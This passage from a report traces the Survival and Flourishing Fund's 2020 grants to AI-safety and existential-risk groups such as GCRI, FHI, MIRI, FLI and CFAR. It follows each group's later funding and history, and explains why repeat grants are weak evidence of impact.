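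The evidence for the rest of the money is less direct. MIRI had told its readers about the $340,000 from the first half of 2020, but does not seem to have announced the $543,000 in the same way. The best general evidence is *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview*, which reports $4.3 million of grants for the year, "mostly" through SFF's rounds. Tallinn's share of the first 2020 round was only $920,000. Even if he had also paid all of his late-2019 grants in 2020, that would make $2.01 million, less than half of the total. So "mostly" can be true only if he counted at least some of the grants from this round. If he counted all of them, the two 2020 rounds made up 84% of his giving for the year. No similar accounts from McCaleb or SFF are available to check the other quarter of this round's money.

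## What became of the funded groups

Sixteen of the 21 recipients later received more money through SFF, directly or through a partner organization. FLI did not, but it later became a Funder. One of the sixteen, FHI at Oxford, closed in 2024.

It is hard to say how much this round contributed to what the groups did next. About 92% of the money was general support, which recipients could combine with other donors' gifts and spend on anything. If a group published nine papers the following year, outsiders could not tell which it would have dropped without the grant.

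Neither SFF nor any of the three Funders appears to have published an evaluation of the round. SFF's announcement and running list give only names, amounts and purposes. In his overview of 2024, Jaan Tallinn (2025) reports totals but does not assess what the grants achieved. Most of the other evidence comes from the groups themselves, often in annual reports where they also ask for donations.

### GCRI: a large grant to a small group

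GCRI's $209,000 grant equaled about 70% of its annual budget, which GCRI (2020) put at about $300,000 in its report for the year. Together with the previous round's $140,000, which executive director Seth Baum announced in *GCRI Receives $140,000 for General Support*, the grant came to more than a year's budget.

The money probably helped GCRI grow. GCRI already had enough reserves to last until early 2022. A year later, according to its *2021 Annual Report*, its budget had risen to about $400,000 and its reserves would last until early 2023. It had nine new publications, and its advisers had spoken with 81 people who wanted to work on catastrophic risk, more than twice as many as in any earlier year.

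All nine publications were about AI, and GCRI credited that focus to another donor, Gordon Irlam. He gave a further $200,000 for AI work in 2022, according to Fitzgerald's *December Newsletter*. SFF's money may still have contributed to the papers, since general support can pay for staff and administration that a project grant leaves out. GCRI wrote that increased funding had let it hire the ethicist Andrea Owe, whose work there had already led to three of the nine publications. SFF's grants were probably part of that increase, but GCRI did not say whose money paid for the post.

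GCRI's work on AI standards is even harder to credit to one donor. Its research director, Tony Barrett, began advising the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on a framework for managing AI risks. Irlam, a donor from outside the round, paid for the start of this work. Barrett then continued it with new funding at a UC Berkeley research center and at BERI, and GCRI thanked a member of FLI's staff for making it possible. GCRI, BERI and FLI were all recipients of the round.

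GCRI had five core team members at its peak in 2021–2022, but only Seth Baum was left after Barrett took a government job in late 2024. In GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), Baum took full responsibility for the team's small size, though he also thought that the field preferred work on single risks to GCRI's broader agenda. GCRI had considered disbanding, but it published five papers in 2024, including a survey of 168 experts on the origin of COVID-19, and it remains active. Baum (2026) lists a series of articles on democracy and catastrophic risk and a report on militaries written with four colleagues.

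SFF's Funders gave GCRI only $116,000 more, in three grants between 2021 and 2024, which is little more than half of what it received in this round.

### FHI: plenty of money, but no freedom to hire

FHI started its Research Scholars Programme in 2018 to give young researchers two years at Oxford to explore large questions about the future. *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like* reports that after almost two years the program had 19 scholars and was recruiting a third cohort. The first group to leave had ten scholars. FHI's *Next steps for departing research scholars* reports that Carina Prunkl was moving to Oxford's new Institute for Ethics in AI, while Cassidy Nelson was staying to help lead FHI's biotechnology team. Nelson later co-wrote *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks. Both had joined the program well before SFF's grant, so their careers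 are evidence for the program rather than for this grant.

FHI's main problem by then was getting permission to use its funds. Sandberg (2024) writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that Oxford's philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020. In 2018, the foundation Open Philanthropy had given FHI £13.3 million, more than 50 times SFF's $248,000. Much of that grant was never spent, because the faculty had little capacity to process new hires and then stopped them altogether. After the donor and the university had both approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account.

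With hindsight, another $248,000 may have done little for an institute in this position. But the freeze began in the same year as the round, and the Recommenders may not have known about it or expected it to last. The scholars' program may also have needed money that FHI could not take from its larger grants.

FHI lost most of its junior researchers over the next few years. Its AI governance team, then its largest, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. In late 2023, the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on April 16, 2024. In its closing statement, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds", a phrase the journalist Tom Ough repeats in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Sandberg, who worked at FHI for many years, warns that his history is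 not impartial, and he does not give the faculty's side in detail.

After SFF's Funders stopped giving through Oxford, they kept supporting the same people. In the first half of 2021, Tallinn and McCaleb gave $495,000 to BERI's collaboration with FHI and $270,000 to the governance team, also through BERI. The independent Centre for the Governance of AI has since received another $1.3 million, plus $970,000 in matching pledges, which a Funder pays only if the group raises money elsewhere.

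### MIRI changed its mind, and FLI became a donor

In 2020 MIRI was mainly a technical research group. Four years later it announced a new top priority, "broad public communication and policy change". It said it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI.

MIRI kept some technical research, but "much less than before", a member of its communications team told Roko (2024) in an EA Forum discussion. It also set up a team to study the technical side of AI governance and did some work in Washington, within the legal limits for charities. At the end of 2024 it had about two years of reserves, according to a summary of MIRI (2024). In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, its best-known researchers, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*,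 a book for the general public.

A donor who supported MIRI in 2020 to advance alignment research has reason to be disappointed, because MIRI came to doubt that such research would succeed in time. But those doubts were about the whole field and the speed of AI progress, so they do not show that MIRI's own research was poor.

After this round, MIRI received nothing from SFF's Funders under its own name until 2024, when it got $54,000. In 2025 Tallinn offered it a matching pledge of $1,607,000, the largest of that round. MIRI had changed its strategy by then, so the pledge reflects Tallinn's and the Recommenders' view of the new work more than it reflects the research funded in 2020.

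FLI does not appear as a recipient in any later round. It no longer needed the money because Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021. By the second half of 2023, FLI was an SFF Funder and gave $1,548,000 to four organizations, including $365,000 to The Future Society, another recipient of the 2020 round. It gave another $1,000,000 in a 2024 round for "flexible hardware-enabled governors", devices that could enforce limits on the use of AI chips. In total, FLI has given about seven times as much through SFF as it received in the 2020 round.

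### CHAI, BERI and the Stanford initiative

CHAI, the largest recipient, never received another grant in its own name. After Tallinn's $898,000 for Critch's work there, Tallinn and McCaleb gave $1,297,000 between late 2021 and early 2023 for BERI's collaboration with CHAI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists no later grants for CHAI. According to the fund, Critch now runs a healthcare AI company and keeps a part-time appointment at CHAI.

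BERI grew into a host for many other projects. In the 2020 round, SFF named it as the receiving charity only for its own grant. In 2026, SFF named it for seven entries, six of which were for collaborations or hosted projects, including the Oxford China Policy Lab and a research laboratory on existential risk at the University of Chicago. BERI itself got $60,000 in late 2023, $126,000 in 2024 and $549,000 in 2026.

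SERI, the Stanford initiative, was running a fellowship program by 2021, and GCRI helped it find mentors. Tallinn and McCaleb gave $347,000 that year to BERI's collaboration with SERI. A program that trains new AI safety researchers by pairing them with experienced mentors also carried SERI's name. SFF listed it in late 2023 as the "SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program", and by 2024 it was a separate charity called MATS Research.

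MATS and its London branch received $1.37 million from Tallinn between late 2023 and 2025, about 11 times the $125,000 SERI got in this round. The 2020 grant may have helped put SERI in a position to start MATS, but SERI had other support, and SFF's list shows no link between the grant and MATS.

### Topos and CFAR: similar grants, different futures

Topos and CFAR received similar amounts in 2020, but their later funding was very different. This table shows the grants each received under its own name.

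| Round | Topos | CFAR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020-H2 | $295,000 | $254,000 |
| 2021-H1 | – | $1,207,000 |
| 2021-H2 | $450,000 | – |
| 2022-H1 | $397,000 | – |
| 2022-H2 | $653,000 | $450,000 |
| 2023-H1 | $69,000 | – |
| 2023-H2 | $4,000 | – |
| 2024 | $613,000 | – |
| 2025 | $200,000 | – |
| 2026 | $225,000 | $5,000 |

The table leaves out two matching pledges to Topos, $20,000 in 2025 and $418,000 in 2026. The 2024 figure includes $400,000 from SFF's Initiative Committee, which recommends grants outside the S-process. Of that, $300,000 was for developing Topos's CatColab software.

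These amounts are a poor measure of performance. Topos received a large amount in 2022, much less in 2023 and more again in 2024. Its needs more likely changed, or different Recommenders judged it, or it still had money left from 2022. CFAR's funding fell from $1.2 million to $5,000, but it may have asked for less or not applied in most of these rounds.

CFAR also handled much more money than it was granted for its own work. Between 2021 and 2024, SFF's Funders sent about $7 million through it to LessWrong and Lightcone Infrastructure. Adding up the grants in SFF's list by receiving charity would therefore greatly overstate the support for CFAR's own work. Lightcone has since set up its own charity.

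### The smaller recipients

The other 12 recipients are harder to trace. The table gives their later support through SFF, excluding matching pledges, and the last year each appears in SFF's list. A group that no longer appears there has not necessarily closed.

| Recipient | Later support | Last appearance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Future Society | $1,212,000 | 2026 |
| Rethink Priorities | $894,000 | 2026, as a host |
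| Center for Innovative Governance Research | $832,000 | 2024, as the Charter Cities Institute |
| The Center for Election Science | $533,000 | 2023 |
| Generation Pledge | $361,000 | 2022 |
| Modeling Cooperation | $314,000 | 2026 |
| Median Group | $250,000 | 2022 |
| AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics and Society | $38,000 | 2022 |
| RadicalxChange Foundation | None of its own | 2024, as a host |
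| The Roots of Progress | None | 2020 |
| Center for Applied Utilitarianism | None | 2020 |
| Effective Thesis | None | 2020 |

Of the groups in SFF's list, Rethink Priorities saw its grants change the most. Its $57,000 in 2020 was for general support, but most of its later money went to particular teams, such as $402,000 for AI governance and strategy in late 2023. It also received grants on behalf of other groups, including Apollo Research, which works on AI scheming, and the research group Epoch AI. Generation Pledge had moved from the Centre for Effective Altruism into its own charity by the first half of 2021. RadicalxChange appeared in the list again only as the recipient of $500,000 for the Collective Intelligence Project.

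### Why renewed funding is weak evidence

SFF's Funders supported 13 of the 21 recipients again under their own names. These 13 had received $1.97 million in the 2020 round and have since received $9.6 million, plus $2.2 million in matching pledges. For several reasons, this repeat support is a weaker endorsement than it appears.

Tallinn supplied about 87% of the $9.6 million, so most of the renewed support came from the donor who had supplied most of the original money. Two of the evaluators, Habryka and Rogstad, had also judged the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round of late 2019. SFF now says its assessors change regularly, but many are anonymous, so outsiders cannot measure the overlap between rounds. A Recommender who liked a group in one round may well like it in the next without having learned anything new about its results.

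BERI, CFAR, Modeling Cooperation, The Future Society and Topos all appear in the 2026 main round, whose total funding was almost 18 times that of the 2020 round. Their combined share of the money fell from 25% in 2020 to less than 3% in 2026, even counting matching pledges, and each group's share shrank. BERI's share fell from about 7% to under 1%, although it received more than twice as many dollars as in 2020.

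A new donor's grants provide slightly better evidence. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined Tallinn as a Funder in 2026 and gave more unconditional money than Tallinn did to four of the five groups, all except CFAR. But both donors drew on evaluations from the same S-process round, so their judgments were not independent.

Groups can also stop receiving money for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. FLI became rich, MATS dropped SERI from its name, and FHI closed after a long conflict with its university. Others may have found different donors and stopped applying.

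A better test would compare the 21 recipients with applicants that SFF narrowly rejected in 2020. If most of the latter also survived and found money elsewhere, the grants may have made less difference than the recipients' later histories suggest. Outsiders cannot make that comparison because SFF did not publish a list of rejected applicants.
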